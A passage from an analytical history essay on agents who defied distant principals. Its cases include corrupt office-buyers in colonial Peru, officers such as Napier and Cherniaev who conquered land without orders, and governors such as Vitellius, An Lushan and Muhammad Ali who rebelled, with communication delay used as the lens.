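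Much of the money came from the *repartimiento*, in which the corregidor forced native people to buy goods from him at inflated prices. He was also their judge, so they could hardly take him to court in his own province.

Corrupt officials left few honest accounts, so Guardado (2018), in *Office-Selling, Corruption, and Long-Term Development in Peru*, used the prices of posts as evidence. Buyers paid more for provinces where they expected to make more. The data cover 49 of Peru's 51 provinces between 1673 and 1752 (*Online Appendix*, 2018). Guardado compared prices in peacetime with prices during European wars, when the crown was desperate for money and less particular about buyers. Guardado reports that provinces where officials could gain more from forced sales fetched prices 16% higher relative to the others, a difference of more than three times an army captain's yearly wage. An early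 version of the study (Guardado Rodriguez, 2013) found that neither salary nor a wish to serve the crown could explain such differences.

The more lucrative provinces also attracted buyers of lower social status, especially in wartime. Guardado considers these men worse officials because, unlike nobles or career soldiers, they had little royal favour to lose, so their *F* in the formula was small. Status is an indirect measure of conduct, and she accepts that outsiders were not inherently dishonest. Selling the post reduced *F* further, because the crown, which was always short of money, had to refund the price if it dismissed a buyer.

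Peru's distance from Madrid was the same in war and peace, so it cannot explain these changes. Guardado's other 2018 study tests the effect of supervision more directly. A provincial governor answered to the nearest audiencia, a court that heard complaints against him and, when he left office, confirmed or rejected the verdict on his conduct. From 1687 the crown sold seats on these courts as well. Of 313 new members up to 1751, 122 had bought their places. To keep the judges impartial, the crown had barred them from owning local property and marrying local women, but it also sold exemptions from these rules. Some judges shared in the profits of the forced sales they were supposed to police.

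To measure the effect on governors, Guardado compared prices for the same post as the membership of its court changed. She used changes caused by judges' deaths, which were unlikely to be related to how attractive the provinces were. When the share of Spanish-born career judges rose by 10%, the price of the posts they supervised fell by 18% on average. Letters to Madrid took just as long whoever the judges were, but buyers evidently cared a good deal about who sat on the court. The prices show what buyers expected to make rather than what they stole.

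The crown knew of the abuses by the 1740s from a report by two officials who had spent years secretly gathering information in what are now Ecuador and Peru. They described graft and cruelty throughout the colonial government and blamed the sale of offices in particular. In the 1770s, after ample time for letters to go back and forth, the bishop of Arequipa was still complaining to the king of the same abuses. The crown had stopped selling the posts in 1751, but some buyers had paid for theirs decades in advance and were still waiting to take office. The crown later legalized the forced sales because they brought in so much money.

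### When private trade helped the employer

Erikson and Bearman argue that the English captains' private trade greatly, though unintentionally, benefited the Company. When the Company left the country trade, Asian commerce was split into regions with few links between them. Captains who carried goods from one region to another brought back price information and found new sources of supply. They were twice as likely as other captains to open new ports.

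Erikson and Bearman tested this by mapping the Company's ports as a network, with each passage between two ports as a link. They compared the network without the private voyages to the network without the same number of other voyages to the same destinations. Removing the private voyages split the networks of 1712, 1720 and 1728 into two separate parts each. The network was always better connected when they removed the other voyages instead.

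This comparison somewhat favours the private traders, because Erikson and Bearman had identified them by their long, looping routes, and a ship that visits more ports creates more links whatever its captain's motives. The result shows that wandering ships joined the regions together. But the Company had ordered its captains not to wander, so their disobedience still deserves some of the credit. A map of ports cannot show whether the Company made more from the new connections than it lost on late ships.

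The argument works best for business that the employer had given up. A captain in the country trade took little from the Company's own sales and depended on its ships and protection, so he had no interest in ruining it. A factor who borrowed the Company's money to buy the same goods it bought was competing with it at its expense. In Peru the crown sold the post of corregidor, and the corregidor recovered the price by making people buy from him. Guardado finds that provinces where the price of the post rose most in wartime had more uprisings while the crown was selling posts than in the decades just after. The local treasury and population, rather than the crown, paid to put the uprisings down.

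The English captains' trade could also harm outsiders. Henry Kent, captain of the *Dragon*, left England for Bengal in November 1752. From April to July 1753 he stopped in Madagascar, where he exchanged guns, ammunition and alcohol for provisions and enslaved people. He took 74 captives on board and another 71 from a second Company ship, and put down a revolt among them. The Company was not officially in the slave trade at the time. Kent missed his season, so his employer lost another year. His route linked East Africa with Bengal and Indonesia. Erikson and Bearman could not find out what he did with the people he carried to Madras.

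## Why did commanders conquer land nobody had told them to take?

An officer who marched across a frontier without orders could leave his government with a province to defend. In *Inadvertent Expansion* (2024), the international relations scholar Nicholas Anderson counts nearly one in four of the great powers' territorial gains since 1816 as conquests of this kind. They were inadvertent only from the capital's point of view, since the officers usually acted deliberately.

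Anderson divides each case into two steps. First, an agent on the spot takes land without authority. Then the capital learns of it and decides whether to keep the land. Delay mainly affects the agent's decision, while the capital's depends more on politics and the danger of war.

### Why an officer would act alone

As in other principal-agent problems, the officer knew more than his superiors and wanted something different. Anderson attributes much of the difference in what they wanted to their positions. Ministers had to think about the whole empire, its budget and the other great powers, so a raid on a distant border seldom looked urgent to them. The officer was responsible for that border and saw the raiders. Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general of India, argued to Queen Victoria in October 1843 that a balance between states kept the peace in Europe, but that Britain had to stay supreme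 in India, where the least hesitation would unite everyone against it.

Officers also wanted promotion and glory, and they risked the state's money and soldiers to get them. Ministers could not easily prevent this by appointing obedient men, because an empire had many remote posts and few good candidates. Victorious officers were also hard to punish because the public tended to admire them.

Delay could help such an officer in three ways. He might have no instructions for his situation, because the capital had not foreseen it and he could not ask in time. He might ignore a clear order because nobody nearby would enforce it. Or he might hurry to finish before an expected order arrived. Faster mail would solve the lack of instructions but do less to stop an officer from ignoring them, though his superiors could find out and recall him sooner.

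### Why a capital would keep what it had not wanted

Suppose that a government is considering a conquest. It should go ahead only if

*V* > *C* + *H* + *D*

where *V* is the value of the land, *C* the cost of conquering it, *H* the cost of holding it, and *D* the expected cost of any wider conflict. If an officer has already conquered the land, *C* is spent whatever the government does. Giving the land up would also have a political cost, *W*. The government should therefore keep it if

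*V* + *W* > *H* + *D*

This is a much easier test to pass, by the amount *C* + *W*. A government could reasonably keep a province that it would never have ordered anyone to take. Anderson's three pressures to accept a fait accompli all fit into this comparison:

- **Sunk costs.** The army has already paid for the conquest in money and lives, so only the cost of holding the land remains. Leaders may also feel that withdrawal would waste the lives, which is a weaker argument but can be a powerful one in a cabinet.
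- **Pressure at home.** Other politicians and the public tend to side with their own countrymen, whoever started the fight. Agents could add to this pressure. Cecil Rhodes recruited young men from influential families for his expedition of 1890 into what became Rhodesia, so that London would feel bound to rescue them.
- **National honour.** Withdrawal might look like weakness. When the explorer Gennadii Nevelskoi annexed the Amur basin in 1850 without permission, Tsar Nicholas I declared that where the Russian flag had once flown, it must never come down.

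The main pressure to reject the land is *D*, which for Anderson covers the risks of economic isolation, war with a strong local power and, above all, a clash with another great power. Governments have sometimes accepted these risks for land they wanted, as the United States did when it annexed Texas in 1845. But the same enemy is more dangerous when an officer's conquest surprises the government, because the government has had no chance to choose its moment and prepare.

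A fait accompli works only if the officer spends *C* before the government can stop him. In the ratio *R* = *L*/*T*, *T* is now the time he needs to complete the conquest. If *R* is above 1, he will already hold the territory when the government's answer to his first report arrives.

### Sind, 1843

Sir Charles Napier, a major general of the East India Company, decided in late 1842 to take Sind, in what is now Pakistan. He thought its rulers tyrannical and untrustworthy. Anderson recounts that Napier wrote in his journal that year, "We have no right to seize Scinde; yet we shall do so". He set out for Hyderabad with 3,000 men in late January 1843. In mid-February he defeated the rulers' much larger army at Miani, where 63 of his own men were killed. He then deposed the rulers, sent them into exile and declared Sind British.

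The march and the decisive battle took about a month. An exchange with London probably took about four months or more in 1843, since a British commander in Burma still had to allow about four months in 1852. *R* was therefore about 4 or more.

The Company's directors passed a resolution condemning Napier and calling for the return of the territory. The prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, privately called the conquest "unconscionable folly", but his government kept Sind. William Gladstone, who was in the cabinet, later recalled that "the mischief of retaining it was less than the mischief of abandoning it", which is the second inequality in words. No rival great power had much at stake in Sind, so *D* was small.

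Peel said that time, distance and the course of events might have left the government no alternative. Distance does explain why London could not forbid the conquest. It is a weaker excuse for keeping the land, although an order to restore the exiled rulers would have arrived months after Napier had dismantled their government. In 1835 the colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, had given up the Transkei region of South Africa, which British agents there had claimed, even though mail from South Africa was also slow. But that land seemed worthless, and the treatment of its people had revolted the British public, so both *V* and *W* were low. Peel could also have given up the land Napier took, though doing so might have been harder for him than for Glenelg.

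Napier comes closest to an agent without instructions, since Anderson cites no order from London that told him to take Sind or forbade it. But he had planned the conquest for some time and does not seem to have asked for instructions. His superior Ellenborough, who was much closer than London, defended the conquest in his letter to the queen. Faster mail to London would have prevented it only if Napier or Ellenborough had wanted London's opinion, or if someone else in India had sent a warning.

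### Tashkent, 1864–65

By the early 1860s Russia had built two lines of forts south into the Kazakh steppe, with a gap of more than 1,000 km between them. In December 1863 Tsar Alexander II ordered the army to join them. Mikhail Cherniaev, who commanded one of the forces, took the town of Aulie-Ata in early June 1864 and wrote to his parents that this was the final goal for the year. In July he advanced on Chimkent, a city about 160 km further on that belonged to the khanate of Kokand, but his force was too small to take it. In August he told the general staff that he would conquer Chimkent "on my own responsibility", and he did so in September.

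The telegraph ran from St Petersburg to Orenburg, on the northern edge of the steppe, but the journey from there to the front took a month, so the communication lag was at least two months, according to Anderson. When the war minister, Dmitry Miliutin, heard of the first attempt on Chimkent, he complained that instructions always arrived too late, but still telegraphed an order to stop Cherniaev. After the city fell, the tsar called its capture "a glorious affair" and decorated Cherniaev, who could reasonably conclude that another success would also be forgiven.

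He set out for Tashkent, the largest city in Central Asia, within a week of taking Chimkent. This time he failed, losing 16 men killed. His immediate superior, the governor of Western Siberia, complained that three of Cherniaev's reports from October had left out the assault and that he had learned of it from private letters. Cherniaev replied that he had reported it. Ministers and governors wrote about the city several times before he tried again in 1865, though not always to him:

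| Date | Order, act or reply |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1864 | The foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, records a firm decision to occupy no more land |
| 9 November | Miliutin, in a note on a War Ministry plan, writes that Cherniaev should choose the border between Chimkent and Tashkent on the spot |
| 2 February 1865 | Miliutin orders, through Orenburg, that Cherniaev undertake nothing without specific orders and reinforcements |
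| 23 February | Gorchakov writes to Nikolai Kryzhanovskii, the new governor of Orenburg, that Russia will influence Tashkent indirectly and not annex it |
| 25 February | Kryzhanovskii tells Cherniaev to help make Tashkent a separate state and "a vassal of Russia" |
| Late April | Cherniaev marches on Tashkent |
| 2 May | He reports that he has advanced without waiting for reinforcements |
| 17 June | Tashkent surrenders |
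| 23 July | Gorchakov complains of his insubordination, but writes that Russia cannot retreat now |

Anderson reads this as disobedience, but Morrison (2014), in *Russia, Khoqand, and the Search for a “Natural” Frontier, 1863–1865*, finds that Cherniaev's orders were much less clear. The plan of January 1864 already provided for moving the frontier to Chimkent later, at a favourable time, but left open who would choose that time. Gorchakov admitted that Chimkent was in the plan only because ministers had thought it lay on the Russian side of a river. In a companion article, *‘Nechto Eroticheskoe’, 'Courir après l'ombre'?* (2014), Morrison argues that the government had also at least tacitly authorised the attack on Tashkent. Governors of Orenburg had wanted the city since the late 1850s, and it is hard to see how Cherniaev could have made it a vassal without driving out Kokand's garrison.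 Morrison adds that the story of an officer out of control was convenient for ministers because it relieved them of responsibility.

Morrison is persuasive about the aim but less so about the timing. Miliutin had told Cherniaev to wait for specific orders and reinforcements, but Cherniaev wrote in his own report that he had not waited for the reinforcements. He must also have had instructions, since Kryzhanovskii's letter should have reached him around the end of March and he answered it on 23 April, less than a week before he marched.

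Cherniaev did hurry, though perhaps to act before Kryzhanovskii arrived rather than before a letter did. Kryzhanovskii planned to visit that summer and had asked him not to move before then. According to several sources that Morrison cites, this request helped prompt the attack, because Cherniaev did not want to share the glory. The slow mail also protected him, since he took the city 46 days after his report of 2 May, about two weeks before an answer from St Petersburg could have arrived.

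Russia annexed Tashkent in August 1866. Kokand was weak, and Britain, the rival Gorchakov worried about, chose not to get involved. By then the tsar had recalled Cherniaev for bad administration as well as disobedience, but received him with an embrace. Morrison thinks Russia would have attacked the city sooner or later, and that Cherniaev decided when Russia advanced but not in which direction. If so, a telegraph line to Chimkent might have delayed the conquest of Tashkent by a year or two.

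### The Zulu War, 1879

Sir Bartle Frere, the British high commissioner for Southern Africa, had gone to Cape Town to unite the region's territories in a confederation. He regarded the Zulu king, Cetshwayo, as a major obstacle, according to South African History Online's *11 December 1878*. The government in London had not dropped the plan, but it was preoccupied with Russia and wanted no fighting in Africa. In November 1878 the colonial secretary, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, wrote to Frere, "We cannot now have a Zulu war", according to the BBC's *Zulu the true story*. Anderson quotes a remark Hicks Beach made to a colleague about Frere shortly before the war: "I cannot really control him without a telegraph".

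No cable reached the Cape yet, so a telegram had to go part of the way by ship. London could, for example, telegraph to the Atlantic island of Madeira to catch a mail steamer there. One that Frere dated 5 November 1878 reached the Colonial Office on the 23rd, as Hicks Beach told the Commons in a reply printed in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. That was 18 days. A full despatch went by ship all the way. A question in Hansard gives 15 January as the arrival date of one that Frere had written on 10 December, or 36 days. If letters to him took equally long, the messages crossed like this:

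| Sent | Message | Arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 1878 | Frere's telegram | 23 November |
| Some time in November | Hicks Beach's letter against a war | 7 December to 5 January (estimate) |
| 21 November | Hicks Beach's despatch, which he said had in effect answered the telegram | about 27 December (estimate) |
| 10 December | Frere's despatch, which saw little hope of avoiding war | 15 January 1879 |
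| 23 January 1879 | Hicks Beach's reply | about 28 February (estimate) |

On 11 December, British officials read out an ultimatum to Cetshwayo's representatives at a crossing on the Tugela river. Its demands included disbanding the Zulu army. Luscombe writes in *The Ultimatum* that the Zulus had one month to comply, so the deadline was about 11 January. Frere's warning that he expected war reached London four days later. On 22 January, a Zulu army destroyed a British force at Isandlwana. In his reply to Frere the next day, Hicks Beach wrote that the government had not yet been able to examine the whole case.

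Frere may not have had London's refusal when he issued the ultimatum, because by these estimates a letter posted after 5 November would have arrived too late. But the despatch of 21 November should have reached him about two weeks before the deadline, and even a letter posted on the last day of November should have arrived in time. He could still have given the Zulus more time and asked London again. Unless the mail was unusually slow, he went to war knowing that his government did not want to fight.

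The dates also suggest that Frere was trying to act before an order from London could reach him. At the speed of his recorded telegrams, an exchange with London took 30 to 36 days, even if a ship was always waiting. The ultimatum gave Cetshwayo about 31 days, and Frere sent his despatch about the prospect of war only the day before his officials delivered the ultimatum. However, he may simply have thought a month was a reasonable time to give Cetshwayo, so the dates alone don't establish his intent.

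London had some warning. On 16 December a member asked in the Commons about a Reuters report, published that morning, that Frere had sent the Zulu king an ultimatum. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach answered that relations were threatening but, he hoped, not quite as bad as the report might imply. Hansard also shows two telegrams from Frere reaching London in July 1879, the faster of which took 15 days. At that speed, the Reuters report would have left the Cape by about 1 December, ten days before the Zulus heard the terms. Hicks Beach had very little time, but he still had a last chance to prevent the war. If he had telegraphed to Madeira on 16 December and a ship had been ready, an order to hold back could have reached the Cape in the first days of January.

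Frere presented the government with a war rather than a conquered province. After Isandlwana, the government could hardly have made peace without seeming to accept defeat, so *W* had become very large. British troops won the decisive battle at Ulundi on 4 July 1879. Britain then broke up the Zulu kingdom but did not annex it until 1887, so the case fits the second step of Anderson's theory less well than Sind or Tashkent do.

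### The valley that Russia gave back

Konstantin von Kaufman, who governed the new Russian province around Tashkent, proposed in 1870 to occupy the Ili valley, just across the border in western China. Muslim rebels had driven out the Chinese authorities, and raids and refugees were crossing the frontier. The government in St Petersburg refused. In February 1871 Kaufman acknowledged in a letter to Miliutin that he was under a "categorical order" not to conquer Chinese land. In May he ordered one of his generals to take the valley. According to Anderson, 1,850 Russian troops crossed the border on 24 June, and on 4 July the general declared the valley Russian "in perpetuity".

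Kaufman clearly ignored his instructions, which he had received in good time and understood. Delay only allowed him to finish before anyone could repeat them, since the campaign took ten days and news took about three weeks to reach the capital. He also had reason to expect forgiveness, because he had kept his post after conquering the khanate of Bukhara without permission in 1868 and refusing an order to return the territory.

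Russia told China on 1 September 1871 that it had occupied the Ili valley, which was how the Chinese government first learned of it. The Russians promised to hand the valley back once China had regained control of the region. Starting in March 1876, a Chinese army retook all of the region except Ili in less than two years. Russia then demanded more for the valley's return, and a treaty of October 1879 gave it the valley's most strategic land and five million roubles. China rejected the treaty in February 1880 and prepared to fight. Russia had about 5,000 soldiers in the area, and its leaders believed that China might have as many as 180,000. In December the tsar's advisers agreed to return the valley to avoid war. Russia handed it over in February 1882, keeping only a small strip of land and receiving nine million roubles.

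The same tsar and war minister had kept Tashkent. Both Kokand cities and the Ili valley lay far beyond the telegraph when Russian officers took them, so delay cannot explain the different outcomes. The pressures to accept were also present again. Miliutin argued in 1879 that "Asiatics" would see the valley's return as a sign that Russia could not hold it. The important difference was *D*. Kokand could not fight back effectively and Britain would not help it, but China was ready for a war that Russia could not afford after its costly war with Turkey in 1877–78.

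Fear of war explains why Russia gave up most of its later demands and kept its promise to return Ili, but not why it first made that promise in 1871, when China was too weak to threaten Russia. The foreign ministry wanted good relations with China, and the promise may have seemed easy to make because the Chinese were unlikely to recover the region soon.

Anderson defines geopolitical risk as an objective condition, but one of his own cases fits his theory better if risk means the danger leaders expected. As he notes in the conclusion to *Inadvertent Expansion*, the French government kept Tonkin, in northern Vietnam, after an officer seized it without orders in 1882–83. The government played down the chance that China would intervene, and war with China followed. A capital judging such a danger from far away depended heavily on reports from the frontier, often written by the officers who had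 taken the land. In the Ili crisis, the tsar's ministers had other evidence because they spent months negotiating with a Chinese envoy in St Petersburg.

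## When did governors rebel?

Cherniaev and Kaufman each commanded an army several weeks from St Petersburg and used it against orders, but neither turned it on the tsar. Rebellion could take three forms. A governor could seize the centre and rule the whole empire. He could break away and govern his territory as a separate state. Or he could still acknowledge the ruler, and perhaps send him tribute, while raising taxes, choosing officials and even fighting wars without permission.

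These acts required different amounts of force. A governor who wanted the throne had to march to the capital and win there, while one who wanted a separate state only had to keep the centre's army out. Governing independently but still in the ruler's name could take less, because the ruler might tolerate it if removing the governor looked too expensive.

Distance slowed armies as well as letters, so its effects are hard to predict. It made it harder for a ruler to stop a governor from breaking away, but also harder for a governor to seize the ruler's throne. A viceroy of Mexico could hardly have taken Madrid even with a large army, since he would have needed a fleet to carry it across the Atlantic.

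### Why an army might stay loyal

The economist Charles Zheng (2015), in *Military Moral Hazard and the Fate of Empires*, reduces an empire to two players, a soldier and a farmer. A neutral planner decides how much power, *x*, to give the soldier. More power makes the soldier more likely to defeat foreign enemies, but also more likely to win if he revolts. If he revolts and wins, he takes all the wealth, and if he loses he gets nothing. He therefore stays loyal if

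*s* ≥ *g*(*x*)

where *s* is the share of the wealth he gets by staying loyal and *g*(*x*) is his chance of winning a revolt. An army with an even chance of winning would have to receive half the empire's wealth. No real army was paid that much, and real commanders also had consciences and feared for their families, so the condition is useful mainly for showing what could change. A weak centre raises *g* for the same army. A commander who expects the ruler to dismiss or kill him has a very low *s*, however well he has been paid so far.

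Delay could affect both sides of this condition. It might raise *g* by giving a rebel time to prepare before the ruler heard of the revolt. It might also raise *x*, since, as Zheng points out, slow information was a reason to give ancient armies the discretion to fight well. Delay would then contribute to rebellion indirectly, by leading rulers to give distant governors large armies.

### The Rhine army in AD 69

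The Roman emperor Nero lost his throne in 68 after two governors turned against him. Vindex, in Gaul, had no legions, and the army of the Rhine destroyed his force. Galba, in Spain, had one legion. Nero killed himself in June after his guard and the Senate deserted him. In A. S. Kline's translation of *The Histories* (2016), Tacitus has Galba admit in a speech that Nero's own savagery and extravagance brought him down, rather than a harmless province or a single legion. Ancient historians composed such speeches themselves, but this one is believable because the two governors had only one legion between them. Tacitus adds that people had now learned that an emperor could be made outside Rome.

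Galba was old and childless, and he refused to pay the guards what others had promised in his name. He had sent Aulus Vitellius to command the army of the lower Rhine, and around 1 December 68 Vitellius inspected its winter quarters. The seven legions on the Rhine were the largest force in the western provinces. Their victory over Vindex had made the soldiers eager for plunder. They had also been slow to abandon Nero and feared that Galba would punish them for it. Rumours spread that he meant to execute some of them and dismiss their best officers.

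On 1 January 69 two legions at Mainz tore down Galba's portraits. According to Tacitus, a standard-bearer brought the news to Vitellius at dinner in Cologne that night. The next day Fabius Valens, who commanded a nearby legion, rode into the city and hailed Vitellius as emperor. The army of the upper Rhine joined him on 3 January. Vitellius had little money, but nearby towns and tribes offered him cash, weapons and horses, and common soldiers gave their savings and the silver fittings from their armour.

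A report of the mutiny prompted Galba to adopt a young nobleman, Piso, as his heir. Piso had been Caesar for four days when both men died on 15 January, so the report took at most ten days to reach Rome. A round trip therefore took about three weeks, while the revolt spread to both Rhine armies in about two days. *R* was around 10, and no order from Rome could have stopped the revolt.

Faster mail might not have saved Galba either, since the mutineers were the strongest army within reach. Tacitus writes that someone held back the news about Vitellius until after Galba's death, and that people in Rome had thought only the army of the upper Rhine had mutinied. Otho, not Vitellius, overthrew Galba. A former governor who had hoped to be Galba's heir, Otho bribed the guards and had them kill him in the middle of Rome. He did not need distance because he had won over the soldiers nearest the emperor.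 Vitellius's generals defeated Otho in northern Italy in April.

Verginius Rufus, another commander in the same crisis, refused the throne when his soldiers offered it to him. He had led the army of the upper Rhine against Vindex. His troops were much the same as Vitellius's and as far from Rome, and the government there was at least as weak. In Tacitus, Valens explains the difference by birth. Verginius came from a modest family, so he could not count on the empire accepting him and would be safe if he declined. Vitellius's father had been consul three times, so no emperor would ever fully trust Vitellius. A commander with an army could revolt against a weak emperor, but he still had to judge whether he would be safer as a subject.

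The legions in Britain were among the furthest from Rome, but they did not join in or make an emperor of their own. Tacitus calls them the most blameless in the empire, and suggests that either the sea cut them off or the fighting in Britain had taught them to hate foreign enemies more than fellow Romans. They were not especially obedient, since their governor soon had to flee from them.

Distance could also keep armies from combining. Several legions from Illyricum, on the eastern side of the Adriatic, sent envoys to Verginius, but nothing came of it. Tacitus remarks that keeping armies far apart is the best way to maintain discipline, because they then share neither their strength nor their faults. Slow mail between governors can therefore protect a ruler by making it harder for them to conspire, even though delays in mail to the capital weaken him.

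### Vespasian in the East

Vespasian was fighting a Jewish revolt next door to Mucianus, the governor of Syria, so the two could consult easily. Vespasian's son Titus carried messages between them. With the troops in Egypt, they had nine legions. Vespasian had accepted Galba as emperor, and he also led his soldiers in the oath of allegiance to Vitellius, but Tacitus writes that they heard it in total silence.

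Vespasian hesitated because the Rhine legions had won a civil war while his own had never fought one, and because numbers could not protect him from a single assassin. A common soldier had killed Scribonianus, an earlier governor who revolted, and the emperor had then promoted the soldier. Tacitus has Mucianus reply that Vitellius had shown that an army could make an emperor, and was now letting his own army go to ruin. Mucianus also reminds Vespasian of Corbulo, a successful general whom Nero had put to death, and tells him, "your only safety is as emperor". In Zheng's terms, Mucianus argues that *g* is high and *s* is low.

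The soldiers also had their own reasons to rebel. Mucianus told a crowd in Antioch that Vitellius planned to send the Syrian legions to the cold of Germany and give their comfortable posts to the German legions. Many of the men had married locally, and nothing angered them or the townspeople more than this claim. Delay may have helped Mucianus, since news of Galba's death had taken up to 27 days to reach Alexandria and nobody in Antioch could have checked his story with Rome in much less than two months.

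The troops in Alexandria swore allegiance to Vespasian on 1 July, and those in Judaea two days later. By 15 July all Syria had followed. If news travelled as fast as the report about Galba, a reply from Vitellius could not have arrived before late August, so *R* was about 4 for these two weeks. Informants from the East had been telling Vitellius that the armies there were loyal, and he had grown more complacent. Agrippa, a client king who was in Rome, received a private message from friends and sailed to join Vespasian before Vitellius knew of the revolt.

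But Vitellius kept his throne beyond those two weeks and lived until 20 December, 172 days after the first oath, so *R* for the whole war was only about 0.3. He had time to respond, but the legions on the Danube declared for Vespasian and defeated his army in October. Their leader, Antonius Primus, invaded Italy without waiting for Mucianus, who was on his way with part of the eastern army. Vespasian had not yet reached Rome himself, and he was already too far away to direct Antonius.

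Vespasian's agents also minted gold and silver at Antioch, allied kings brought him troops and treasure, and he controlled Egypt, which supplied grain to Rome. Tacitus notes that the governors of the provinces from Greece to the Black Sea and Armenia had no legions, and they all swore allegiance to him. Some of them were about as far from Rome as he was and faced the same weak emperor, but without legions they could only choose whom to follow.

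### An Lushan, 755

An Lushan commanded three frontier armies in north-eastern China, with garrisons of about 164,000 men. Zheng notes that provincial commanders under the Tang dynasty gained both civil and military authority over their regions. An could therefore draw on local taxes and supplies as well as his troops. Emperor Xuanzong had trusted him for years and kept adding to his command.

By 755 Xuanzong was about seventy. Yang Guozhong, a relative of the emperor's favourite consort, had been chief minister since 752. He had once been An's ally but was now his enemy. Yang told the emperor repeatedly that An would rebel, and had some of An's associates in the capital arrested. Yang may have been right all along. He may also have convinced An that he would lose his command, and probably his life, once the old emperor could no longer protect him. Either way, An had less reason to expect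 that loyalty would be rewarded.

On 16 December 755 An marched south from his base near modern Beijing. He professed loyalty to the emperor and claimed to have secret orders from him to remove Yang. He took Luoyang, the eastern capital, 33 days later, and on 5 February 756 he proclaimed himself emperor of a new dynasty.

Delay explains very little of this. The court had firm news within about a week of the revolt. If a round trip took two weeks, *R* for the march on Luoyang was about 0.4, and the emperor had time to send generals and raise recruits. But his best troops were on the frontiers, and new recruits could not stop An's veterans. The emperor is also said to have dismissed the first reports as inventions by An's enemies. He had heard such warnings for years from a minister with an obvious grudge, so getting the reports sooner would not have made him believe them.

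The rebels captured the main capital, Chang'an, in the summer of 756, after the emperor had fled. An's son had him murdered the following January, but the war continued until 763. To end it, the court confirmed several surrendered rebel generals as governors in the north-east. Some of them and their successors kept the taxes they collected and passed their posts to their heirs, while still accepting titles from the emperor. After An failed to take over the central government, these men found that they could govern their provinces independently within about a week's ride of the capital.

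### Muhammad Ali, 1831

Muhammad Ali had governed Egypt for the Ottoman sultan since 1805. He had sent troops to help the sultan, Mahmud II, against the Greek revolt of the 1820s, and wanted Syria in return. When Mahmud refused, Muhammad Ali invaded Syria in October 1831. He justified the invasion by citing a quarrel with the governor of Acre, who was sheltering Egyptian peasants who had fled taxes and conscription.

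He had an army of 50,000 regular soldiers for the conquest, trained in European methods, and 7,000 irregulars. To pay for the army, he had taken control of most of Egypt's farmland, and he bought crops such as cotton from the peasants at fixed prices and resold them at a profit. Few other governors had so much income outside their ruler's control.

Mahmud had reigned in Constantinople since 1808 and faced no dispute over the succession, but he was militarily weak. In 1826 he had destroyed the Janissaries, the old infantry corps, because they blocked his reforms. He had then lost a fleet at Navarino and a war with Russia. His new army was large but inexperienced. On 21 December 1832, at Konya in Anatolia, Muhammad Ali's son Ibrahim defeated about 50,000 Ottoman troops with 15,000 of his own and captured the grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister.

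Alexandria is less than 800 nautical miles from Constantinople by sea, or about a week at a steady five knots. Contrary winds could make the voyage longer, but a round trip still took only a few weeks, while the war lasted nineteen months and the siege of Acre alone about six. The sultan had plenty of time to order his governor, Muhammad Ali, to withdraw. He declared him a rebel in 1832, but Muhammad Ali kept fighting because he was winning.

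After Konya, little stood between Ibrahim and the capital, but he stopped at Kütahya, partly because Tsar Nicholas I was sending troops to protect the sultan. The settlement of May 1833 made Ibrahim governor of Syria and Adana. Muhammad Ali remained the sultan's vassal and paid him an annual tribute, but did not get the hereditary title he wanted. In 1838 he told European consuls that he intended to declare independence, but gave up the idea when the powers objected. British and Austrian forces joined a second war against him in 1840. He lost Syria, but the sultan granted his family hereditary rule over Egypt.

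Muhammad Ali ruled alone but in Sultan Mahmud's name, though he had considered breaking away. He probably held back more because of Russia and Britain than because of the sultan, whom he had defeated. Using the sultan's name also helped him, since many of his Muslim subjects regarded Mahmud as their lawful sovereign.

### The Spanish viceroys

A viceroy of Mexico waited much longer for an answer than any of these rebels did. At the speed the New Laws travelled to Mexico City, a question and its answer would have taken nearly nine months, and the wait in Peru was even longer. Silver mines made both viceroyalties rich. If delay were enough to cause rebellion, some viceroy should have rebelled.

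No viceroy of New Spain seems to have declared independence or made war on the king in the nearly three centuries before 1808. José de Iturrigaray, who took office in 1803, was the 56th viceroy on the usual list. Gonzalo Pizarro did fight the crown in Peru, but he had come to power by overthrowing a viceroy. In 1642, two years after Portugal broke away from the Spanish monarchy, Bishop Juan de Palafox removed the viceroy of New Spain, the Duke of Escalona, on suspicion of disloyalty. Escalona's family had ties to the new Portuguese king, but the crown later cleared him.

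The viceroys stayed loyal even when the throne was disputed. Charles II of Spain died childless in 1700, and a Bourbon and a Habsburg fought over his empire until 1714. The viceroys of Mexico and Peru recognised the Bourbon, Philip V, and neither used the war to set up his own state. Delay combined with a weak centre was therefore not enough to make them rebel.

The viceroys did not have armies like those of An or Muhammad Ali. Until the 1760s Spain kept few regular troops in the Americas, mostly in ports and on exposed frontiers. A viceroy who broke with the king would have had to persuade merchants, judges, bishops and militiamen to follow him, and many of them owed their positions to the crown. He also governed for only a few years and faced a judicial review afterwards, so his lack of soldiers was not the only reason he stayed loyal.

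### Mexico and Peru after 1808

In May 1808 Napoleon forced the Spanish royal family to give up the throne and held them in France. The news reached Mexico City about ten weeks later, on 14 July. On 19 July two members of the city council, Juan Francisco Azcárate and Francisco Primo de Verdad, proposed a provisional government of New Spain headed by the viceroy, Iturrigaray. They argued that New Spain had to govern itself in the king's name because he was a prisoner and foreign troops were in Spain. Iturrigaray accepted the plan, but the judges of the audiencia did not.

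Rival committees in Spain each claimed to govern for the captive Ferdinand VII and asked Mexico to recognise them. A round trip to Spain would have taken about five months, but even with faster ships, writing to Spain could not have settled which committee to recognise, because there was no longer a king there to decide.

On the night of 15 September, Gabriel de Yermo, a rich Spanish-born landowner, led a few hundred armed men into the palace and arrested the viceroy, Iturrigaray. The plotters replaced him with an elderly officer, Pedro de Garibay, and sent Iturrigaray to Spain. Iturrigaray may have wanted independence, or just a larger role for himself until the king returned. His opponents also professed loyalty to Ferdinand, although they had overthrown the king's viceroy without authority. The imperial government was weak and Iturrigaray had a large revenue, but the militia regiments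 he had gathered near the Gulf coast were too far from the capital to help him.

People other than the governors led the break with Spain. In 1810 leading citizens in Caracas and Buenos Aires removed the governors and formed committees that at first ruled in King Ferdinand's name. In Mexico a parish priest, Miguel Hidalgo, began an armed revolt that September. Some of these movements may have professed loyalty only to hide a goal of independence, while others seem to have changed their aims during the war.

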